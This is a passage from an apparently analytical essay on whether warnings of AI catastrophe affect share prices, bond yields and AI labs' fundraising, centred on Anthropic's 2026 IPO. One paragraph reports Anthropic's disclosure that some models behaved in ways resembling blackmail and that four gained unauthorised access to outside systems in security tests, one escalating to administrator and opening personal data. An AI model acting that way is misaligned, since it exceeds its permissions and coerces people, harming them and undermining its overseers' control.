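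Flight's stronger arguments were about speed and spending. Companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first, and replacing most office workers would require vastly more computing power. That demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. Flight also argued that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. For Citrini's slump to happen, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend almost none of their profits.

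Krugman made a similar argument. Streaming destroyed the video rental business within a few years, but he could not think of a case in which this kind of disruption caused an economic crisis. He thought AI might be an exception if the people and companies that lose from it have heavy debts, because they may then cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He found no evidence of this.

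The investor Michael Bloch published an optimistic answer to Citrini in the same form. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) describes a June 2028 in which unemployment is 3.1 percent and the S&P 500 is above 12,000. The Star reported 1.1 million views for the essay, about a ninth of Citrini's, and little market reaction.

Bloch's essay was only partly the opposite of Citrini's, so the comparison is weak evidence that only pessimistic stories move markets. Bloch agreed that AI would cut the profits of many software companies and that DoorDash would have to accept a much smaller share of each order. Investors in those companies would have had reason to sell after reading either essay. Share prices may also have already reflected optimism about AI, which was widespread before February.

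Investors sometimes treat job losses as good news. On the Thursday after the memo appeared, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut 40 percent of its staff and attributed the cuts to AI. Block's shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day. The story of mass job loss is good news for companies that might save on wages, even though it is bad news for companies whose customers could replace them with AI.

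### DeepSeek and the falls of autumn 2026

DeepSeek had set off a larger fall a year earlier. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares dropped about 17 percent, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. DeepSeek's cheap model was promising for anyone who wanted to use AI, but it made investors wonder whether AI companies would need so many of Nvidia's chips.

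The story's effect is easier to separate from that of other news in this case, because most of the losses were among companies that supplied chips, equipment or electricity for AI, while Apple's shares rose about 3 percent. General bad news about the economy would not have produced that pattern. President Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs the day before, but the two countries settled the dispute by Sunday night.

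The timing suggests that attention mattered as well as facts. The model had been out for a week, and DeepSeek had published a low training cost for an earlier one in December, but investors sold only after the app's popularity spread the story much more widely. Unlike Citrini's memo, the story came with a working product, so investors who sold Nvidia were responding to real evidence, although they had been slow to notice it.

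Share prices fell in autumn 2026 because of concerns about the cost of the AI boom. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to investors' doubts that AI spending would pay for itself, worries about how companies would finance it, and fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

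Some of these worries were based on new facts. The elections had taken place two days earlier, and several of the biggest technology companies had just reported spending more cash than they took in. The story that AI is a bubble was much older, so it cannot by itself explain why investors sold that Thursday. They may have found it more convincing once the companies' accounts seemed to support it.

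The selling continued into December. In *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). But investors had not turned against every AI company, since they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November.

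Researchers at the labs were warning loudly of extinction that autumn, but the press attributed the falls to debts, profits and elections. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) had likewise attributed the sell-offs before Citrini's memo to fears such as cheaper Chinese competition and a bubble. Such explanations are partly guesswork, because journalists can't ask everyone who sold.

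### When fear reaches households

A frightening story can also hurt the economy without first affecting share prices. In an essay for The New York Times on 22 June 2026, Shiller argued that fear of losing work to AI could help cause the slump that people fear. New Savanna's *NYTimes Opinion* (2026) quotes his examples of decisions that such fear might affect: whether to buy a big house, pay for a private school or have children. If millions of people become more cautious, businesses sell less and hire fewer workers, which makes the story about AI seem to have come true.

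*Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the history Shiller used to support the argument. Only about 2 percent of American households owned shares in 1929, so the stock market crash could not directly have ruined most families. Shiller blames the depth of the Great Depression on people who suddenly felt unsure of their future income and stopped spending. Journalists called the 1957 recession the "Automation Recession" and blamed machines in factories, but later accounts describe it as an ordinary downturn.

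His most useful evidence is a recent study of one of President Franklin Roosevelt's "fireside chats", broadcast by radio in 1935. It found that spending then rose more in cities where more people could hear the broadcast. Comparing cities helps to separate the effect of the speech from that of national events. But Roosevelt was calming the public, so the study is limited evidence of how people respond when a technology executive alarms them.

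In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. But the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI. According to Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, Shiller cited reports that fear of AI was worsening a freeze in hiring and contributing to record lows in consumer sentiment. He did not estimate how much of either was due to AI, and people had many other reasons to be pessimistic, including tariffs.

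Fear of AI can reduce spending before AI raises productivity, so the usual reply to Citrini does not fully answer Shiller. Flight and Krugman argued that the productivity gains would lower prices and raise somebody's income, which would keep total spending up. But a family that cancels a holiday because of something it read about AI spends less now, even if AI eventually makes holidays cheaper.

Shiller put much of the blame on AI executives. Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though he later became less certain about the timing. Shiller accepted that talk of a dangerously powerful model might help a company sell it, but noted that selling anything is harder in a recession. If he is right, a warning that helps one lab could reduce the whole industry's income.

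### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Government bonds allow a broader test than shares because they pay the same amount whichever companies succeed. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today. An extra $1,000 will matter less to them then, so it makes sense to spend more now and perhaps borrow. If most people think this way, more people want to borrow than to lend, and interest rates rise until lending matches borrowing.

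Expecting extinction has the same effect for a grimmer reason. Suppose a lender normally wants $105 next year in return for $100 today. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, the lender needs about $117 to get the same expected return (105 ÷ 0.9). A standard formula combines the two effects:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, p is the yearly chance that money stops mattering, and g is the growth people expect in their consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and economists often set it at about 2. The last term has a minus sign because people save more when they are unsure about the future, and σ measures that uncertainty.

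With γ at 2, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 11 percent a year would raise the interest rate by 18 percentage points (2 × 9). Fear of extinction has a smaller effect unless the danger is very close. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, if spread evenly over 20 years, is a yearly chance of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 percent, which would raise the rate by the same number of percentage points.

When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within that time or the market was badly wrong. By their reasoning, if lenders believed stories of AI promise or extinction, borrowing to build data centres would become more expensive, which complicates the idea that such stories draw in capital.

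*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) developed the theory further, and a later version supports it with data showing that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates. Other economists doubt that the theory would hold for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have little reason to save for growth that mostly means more of what they already have, but they may want to save to afford new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of life.

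### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used an event study to test how American government bonds responded when labs released new models. An event study compares prices around dated events with their normal movement. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

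Bond yields fell, at some maturities by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. That is a large move for such a heavily traded market. On a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price by about 3 percent. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

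Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often such falls would happen by chance. They picked 30 random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. For most bonds of five years or longer, yields rarely fell as much around the random dates as around the real releases, measured over a window of 15 trading days on each side.

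The researchers also separated good news about AI's progress from bad. They checked whether the expected arrival date of general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, became earlier or later around each release. It became earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 but showed no significant change around the 13. Within the 15-day windows, yields also tended to fall more when the expected date moved earlier by a larger amount.

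This result is fairly robust, though some checks weakened it. Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three releases at a time, controlled for economic news and tried other sets of comparison dates, and yields still fell around the releases that suggested faster progress. But the falls were no longer statistically significant when they removed some combinations of releases. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bonds at once, the result for all 30 releases remained significant in the 15-day window but not in the 30-day one.

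The releases also came close together, with 16 of the 30 in 2025. Their windows often overlapped, so the researchers had to divide a single trading day's movement among several releases. The results are also hard to reconcile with the overall change in yields. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would total 3 points, but the yield on ten-year government bonds was about half a point higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either other forces pushed yields up by more than 3 points, or much of each fall eventually reversed.

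Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved in a consistently unusual way around the releases. Investors may have already expected them, or good news for one company may have been bad news for another.

### What investors might have been thinking

If the prospect of either extreme growth or extinction should raise yields, falling yields look like evidence that investors came to think both less likely. Taken at face value, the simplest model implies that an average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) by 0.098 points. Both changes would lower the interest rate by the same amount, because the formula above multiplies growth by γ, which is 2.

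Over 30 releases, this would add up to 1.47 percentage points less growth per year or a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi consider these changes surprisingly large. It would also be odd for investors to become less hopeful about growth, and less worried about extinction, just when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation, because the prices of ordinary bonds also rose relative to those of inflation-protected bonds.

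The same falls in yields have led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted an earlier version of the study and answered its title question "No". In the revised version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because they respond to evidence of it. The conclusion changed partly because of several newer theories in which good news about AI lowers yields.

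In Caleb Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The profits go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who depend on wages expect to become poorer, so they save more and buy safe bonds. So a bond buyer in this model can believe in both the promise of AI and mass job loss.

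The prediction depends heavily on the assumptions. In Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting powerful AI raises interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi point to another theory, Caballero's model of the AI boom, which doesn't depend on fear. If good news about AI makes wealthy savers richer, they have more money to lend, and interest rates fall.

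Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, look at the US government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which makes the government's debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. They warn that Congress might give the windfall away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

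If AI made the debt safer, insurance against an American default should get cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear fall in the price of five-year insurance contracts, although yields on five-year bonds fell. This is evidence against the theory but does not rule it out, since default is only one of the risks bondholders face.

Andrews and Farboodi also report a result from Daniel Björkegren, who built on an earlier version of their study. He found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Maresca's theory might explain this if investors expect the gains from closed models to go mainly to shareholders and the gains from open models to reach more people. But Andrews and Farboodi got similar overall results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight,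 so the difference needs more testing.

These explanations leave it unclear why yields fell after good news about progress but did not rise after bad news. The bad news may not have been very bad. The Metaculus estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast for general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

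### Ten years of warnings in the Wall Street Journal

The bond studies measure responses to new models, which change both the technology and the stories about it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, started from the stories instead, collecting 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained at least one term for AI and one for risk. Such articles made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025.

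A computer program sorted the articles into recurring topics, which Shen matched with seven risk categories from an MIT database. Only four categories produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. The category for unsafe or failing AI systems, the closest to loss of control, did not.

Shen then calculated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news. If investors regard exposure to one kind of news as a risk, they should demand a higher return for owning the most exposed shares, in which case economists say the risk is "priced".

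Only exposure to news about misinformation was reliably linked to differences in share returns. The shares that rose most when this news increased unexpectedly earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent more per month (about 6 to 7 percent a year) than those that rose least or fell most, after adjusting for other known risks. The result held in every version of the main test.

The label is misleading, however, because the result has more to do with regulation than with fake videos. Shen found that on the days with the most "misinformation" news, the articles were mostly about policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary promises by technology companies. Shen thinks this news helped companies that invest heavily by making future rules clearer. Owners of those companies' shares earned extra returns for accepting the risk that the rules would become less clear.

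Shen's study does not contradict the evidence from February 2026. Its category that includes job loss also covers inequality, energy use and environmental damage, and the effects of these topics on share prices may cancel out. The method tests for lasting differences in returns, so it could also miss a scare that moved prices for a day or a week.

### Which stories of peril move prices

Share prices have responded most visibly to stories in which AI takes business from particular companies. Investors who believed that programmers would soon build rivals to DoorDash could sell DoorDash shares. The broader story of mass job loss is harder to trade on, because an employer that dismisses workers may become more profitable while shops lose sales to those workers.

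Investors seem to respond to misuse mainly when it creates winners and losers, and not always in the expected direction. In February 2026 they sold shares in computer security firms because Anthropic's new tool looked like a competitor, whereas fear of AI-assisted attacks might have led them to buy. Shen's measure of news about malicious use was also not reliably priced.

Fear of extinction has had no clear effect on prices. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that growing fear would raise long-term yields, but yields fell around the releases that suggested faster progress. This is evidence against a large increase in fear among bond investors, although wealthy people's saving or hopes for the government's finances could have hidden a smaller one. Share prices are even weaker evidence, because extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it gives investors no reason to prefer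 one company over another.

A more direct test would apply Andrews and Farboodi's method to public warnings of extinction made on days when no lab released a model or reported earnings. Even then, unchanged prices could mean that investors did not believe the warnings, had heard them before, or saw nothing useful to buy or sell.

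## Whether warnings of catastrophe help to raise money

Some critics of the AI industry would not expect talk of extinction to hurt AI shares. They argue that a technology able to end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and that investors will want to own part of anything so powerful. On this view, a company that warns of catastrophe is also telling investors how much its product can do.

### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

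Lee Vinsel's 2021 essay on "criti-hype" was aimed more at critics of technology companies than at the companies. Vinsel complained that academics, journalists and film-makers accepted the companies' boasts and merely presented them as bad news instead of good. Vinsel's examples included the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. If a social media company tells advertisers that it can influence what people buy, and a critic then warns the public that the company can control what people think, an advertiser who hears both will conclude that the product works.

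By 2026 critics were making a similar complaint about AI companies' own staff. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it would be unclear what investors were paying for. Proof that AI is dangerous would answer Vinsel's complaint, which depends on the claims being inflated, but it would not answer Serazio, who accepts that a warning can be both sincere and useful to a seller.

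Serazio also points out that the 2023 pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, though most of that money arrived only after the products had improved.

Critics on both sides of the debate over how fast AI should develop doubt AI companies' motives. Direct Message News reports that the investor David Sacks, who wants faster development, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute and wants AI to slow down, accuses the company of warning about catastrophe in public while racing in private to develop AI. One version of this charge is that Anthropic's leaders boast to prospective investors about self-improving AI, which they say could cause extinction. If so, the company tells investors mainly about what the technology can do and directs its warnings at other people.

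AI companies' paid advertising gives the argument little support. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials promote AI for tasks like organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. But investors may not want what customers want, and a company can run cheerful commercials while its chief executive warns of catastrophe.

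### How extinction can drop out of the price

An investor choosing between shares, government bonds and gold can ignore the risk of human extinction, because extinction would make all three worthless. The choice matters only if people survive, and powerful AI could make some of those futures very profitable.

Suppose an AI share will pay $1 in an ordinary future and $10 in an AI boom, while a safe asset will pay $1 in both. An investor at first thinks an ordinary future is 95 percent likely, a boom 5 percent likely and extinction impossible. By this estimate, the share will pay $1.45 on average (0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $10), so it is worth 1.45 safe assets.

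The investor then hears that AI is much more powerful and more dangerous than it seemed, and changes the chances to 72 percent for an ordinary future, 18 percent for a boom and 10 percent for extinction. The average payment from the share rises to $2.52 (0.72 × 1 + 0.18 × 10). The average payment from the safe asset falls to $0.90, because it pays nothing after extinction either. The share is now worth 2.8 safe assets (2.52 ÷ 0.90), almost twice as many as before, even though the investor thinks extinction is more likely.

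The whole increase comes from the higher chance of a boom, which has risen from 5 to 20 percent (18 ÷ 90) among the futures in which people survive. Someone who expected a 20 percent chance of a boom and no extinction would also value the share at 2.8 safe assets. The table adds cases in which the investor learns only about the danger, or in which the danger is a government ban that makes the share worthless but doesn't affect the safe asset.

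| What the investor believes | Ordinary future | Boom | Disaster | Value of the share, in safe assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is modest and safe | 95% | 5% | None | 1.45 |
| AI is powerful and might kill everyone | 72% | 18% | 10% (extinction) | 2.80 |
| AI might kill everyone but is no more profitable | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% (extinction) | 1.45 |
| AI is powerful and might be illegal soon | 72% | 18% | 10% (ban) | 2.52 |
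| AI might be illegal soon and is no more profitable | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% (ban) | 1.31 |

In this example, a warning of extinction raises the share's value only if it also convinces the investor that a boom is more likely. A product demonstration or a good sales report could do that too, probably better.

The example also assumes investors are risk neutral, meaning they value an extra dollar equally in every future. Most people value it less when they are richer. If a boom doubled everyone's consumption, an extra dollar might be worth only a quarter as much (with γ at 2, as in the interest rate formula). The same story would then raise the share's value from about 1.12 to 1.53 safe assets, a gain of 37 percent instead of 93 percent. If the boom made everyone ten times richer, the gain would be less than 2 percent.

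An office worker who expects to lose a job in an AI boom might need money most if that boom happens. If an extra dollar were worth twice as much to this worker in a boom, the share's value would rise from about 1.86 to 4 safe assets. Buying AI shares would be a kind of insurance against job loss, so the story of mass job loss could also help to sell them.

Investors can also spend their money instead of saving it, and the risk of extinction does affect that choice. If we ignore ordinary interest, the story of power and danger raises the share's present value from $1.45 to $2.52. A story of danger alone lowers it to about $1.31, for the same reason that it should raise interest rates.

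The calculation also assumes that shareholders would keep the profits of a boom, which competition, taxes or nationalisation might take away. And it assumes that investors can't affect the danger, which is roughly true of a person buying ten shares but less so of a fund that puts billions of dollars into a lab. A fund manager who thought the money would make extinction more likely might refuse to invest at any price.

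### Disasters that leave shareholders alive

Most disasters that an AI company could cause would leave survivors, and some of them would sue. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, or a disease that someone designed with a chatbot's help, could bankrupt the company responsible, while government bonds would continue to pay interest. Warnings about such disasters therefore give investors a reason to pay less for shares in AI companies.

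Anthropic described many dangers of this kind to its investors. Nolan quotes the company's statement that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly even for "the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged it could suffer from an accident at another lab, because the public might turn against the whole industry and governments might respond with sweeping rules.

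Warnings can also cost a company money if plaintiffs use them in court. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". People who sue over an accident often try to show that the company knew of the danger, and a chief executive who has talked about catastrophe for years can't easily claim ignorance. In November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders praised a lawsuit in which, as he described it, California accused OpenAI of "knowingly" building AI models without safeguards.

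A lab can also lose customers by acting on its fears. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court panel upheld the label. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

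### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic began its prospectus with the benefits AI might bring. In the introduction, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and greatly increase economic growth. It expected AI to change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet had.

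The risks came later and took up 69,800 words. According to Mills, Meta used only 15,600 words for the risks in its IPO filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and hardly anyone worries that quantum computers will wipe out humanity, so length is a poor measure of how frightening a prospectus is. Much of Anthropic's list concerned ordinary business problems, such as keeping important staff, finding enough computing power and depending on a few large customers.

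The best-known sentence in the list is heavily qualified. Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if they were "not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". The company added that this applied particularly to systems that people misused, copied or turned into weapons, or that could "operate with a high degree of autonomy".

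Anthropic reported a concern but gave investors no estimate of how likely extinction was, although Amodei had given one in public. In September Semafor had published a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company. Its opening admission, that the company's products might cause the collapse of civilisation, was stronger than Anthropic's real sentence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes the risk of extinction very seriously and so may have a high standard for a proper warning. Still, if Anthropic's executives believed that talk of extinction attracted investors, they made surprisingly little use of it in a document written for investors.

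Many of those investors had already heard more alarming warnings from Amodei. In September he said that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's lawyers may have toned down the prospectus knowing that everyone was familiar with his views.

The company said more directly that some of its models had already behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, and that four had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also said that its most capable models could meaningfully help people who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons.

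These incidents are better evidence of power than any forecast about extinction, so Serazio's argument should apply to them especially well. They could also put customers off. A bank might be impressed that a model can break into computers but still not want to run it on its own systems.

Anthropic probably included the warning in its prospectus mainly because it had a legal duty to list risks. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told the Associated Press that companies must do this "very clearly". Amodei and several employees had already talked about extinction in public. If Anthropic had left the warning out and a serious accident had followed, shareholders could have argued that the company had misled them. Anthropic would have needed to include the warning even if it was certain to drive investors away.

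No such law required Amodei to speak or write publicly about the dangers of AI, so the marketing argument is more plausible for his interviews and essays than for the prospectus.

### Selling safety

Anthropic uses danger to sell its products, but not in the way Serazio describes. Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is "in some ways" the company's main selling point, and notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how much it cares about safety. The founders wrote in their letter to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world enjoy the benefits of AI "and avoid its dangers".

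A hospital that worries about AI may pay more for a model from a careful company, just as a nervous flyer may pay more for an airline with a good safety record. The hospital only needs to believe that models can make serious mistakes and that Anthropic's make fewer, not that AI is almost infinitely powerful. This reasoning applies much better to leaked records and bad advice than to extinction, since a careless lab could kill the careful lab's customers too.

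A commitment to caution can make a company less attractive to investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the legal duty to balance these interests might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

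On the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, Amodei promised to pace the development of AI, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that it was safe. An investor who believed him should have allowed for delayed products and lost sales. Mowshowitz, however, read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, so shareholders may not have expected much delay.

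### The largest share sale in history

Demand for Anthropic's shares grew even after the list of risks had been public for three weeks. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion and beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

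When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks running it had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the sale's total to $93.5 billion. Seven companies also bought $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Altogether, investors paid about $119.5 billion.

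Anthropic's share price rose above the $83 offer price and then fell below it. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, even though the Nasdaq fell 2.3 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By 24 November they were down to $81.91, after touching $75.61 during the day, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The warnings in the prospectus did not change over those days, so they are unlikely to explain either the rise or the fall.

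The warning of extinction didn't stop investors from buying a record amount of shares in the sale, but nobody knows whether it helped, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without it. SpaceX had raised nearly as much five months earlier with a 38-page list of risks, while Anthropic's list was more than 90 pages long.

Anthropic's sales are a more obvious reason to buy its shares. According to Mowshowitz, revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If revenue kept growing at that rate for a year, it would more than quadruple, and the IPO valuation would go from 22 times annualised revenue to about five times. Such rapid growth may well not last, and expecting it to is itself a story of AI promise, but an investor could believe that story without considering extinction.

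People betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets paid attention to sales. Mowshowitz considers 45 percent disappointing by the company's standards, and when the figure came out, the value implied by those bets fell by about 4 percent.

The seven companies that bought shares privately also had commercial reasons to invest. They make chips or sell computing power, so part of their $26.0 billion may come back to them as orders, as in earlier supplier-financed deals.

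### Warnings that are hard to explain as marketing

People warned about intelligent machines long before companies sold them. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His former colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about AI accidents, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The warnings therefore can't have started as marketing, although marketing could be one reason companies repeat them.

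Many people who give warnings also have nothing to gain from AI sales. The halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants would ruin the labs' shareholders. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. This doesn't refute Vinsel's argument, however, because even sincere critics can provide free publicity.

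The political response to the warnings is stronger evidence, because it has done Anthropic some harm, and a company that cared only about raising money would have had good reason to keep its staff quiet. After Coxon's resignation, Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they became entangled with public markets. Sacks, who has little in common with either senator, said that the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

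Some critics reply that regulation benefits large companies. If a government required every new model to pass tests costing $50 million, Anthropic could easily pay, while a small competitor might have to give up. This suspicion is reasonable for rules on testing or licences, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt the leading labs most. A lab that publicly warns that its technology could cause extinction can't control which of these policies politicians will prefer.

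The clearest case of fear of catastrophe helping to raise money is Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on preventing human extinction, led the round. For an investor like Tallinn, a lab's concern about the danger was one reason to support it.

Tallinn's case differs from the one critics have in mind, because he was already worried about AI and didn't need a warning to convince him it was powerful. The sum was also only about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in November 2026. Too few investors share his concerns to account for the rest of the money.

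### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the argument by giving several thousand people $1,000 each to divide between AI shares and government bonds, and letting them keep whatever their choices earned. Everyone would read the same description of the AI companies' products and sales, and a randomly chosen half would also read a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Before investing, everyone would estimate the chances of an AI boom and of extinction.

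If the critics are right, people who read the warning should buy more AI shares and think a boom more likely. If the warning only made them more afraid of extinction, their division of the money should stay about the same, as in the third row of the table. If they bought fewer AI shares, the warning would be bad for business. Other groups could read warnings about misuse, lawsuits or a possible ban. These should make the shares less attractive, unless they also make AI seem more powerful.

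Participants who had never heard that AI might kill everyone would be hard to find, so one more warning might have little effect. The fund managers and executives whose decisions matter most are the hardest to recruit, and they may respond differently from volunteers with $1,000. Researchers could give professional investors the same materials and ask how much they would pay for a made-up company's shares, but the investors would have none of their own money at stake.

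## How the stories affect competition between labs

Jaan Tallinn has long feared that AI could end humanity, yet he helped fund two of the companies building it. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

Fear of AI can therefore add competitors to a race, but it can also lead existing ones to slow down, which was the aim of the 2023 pause letter. A simple mathematical model helps show when each effect is likely to be stronger.

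### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

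A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the follower will overtake if

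s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is higher than that) and no more.

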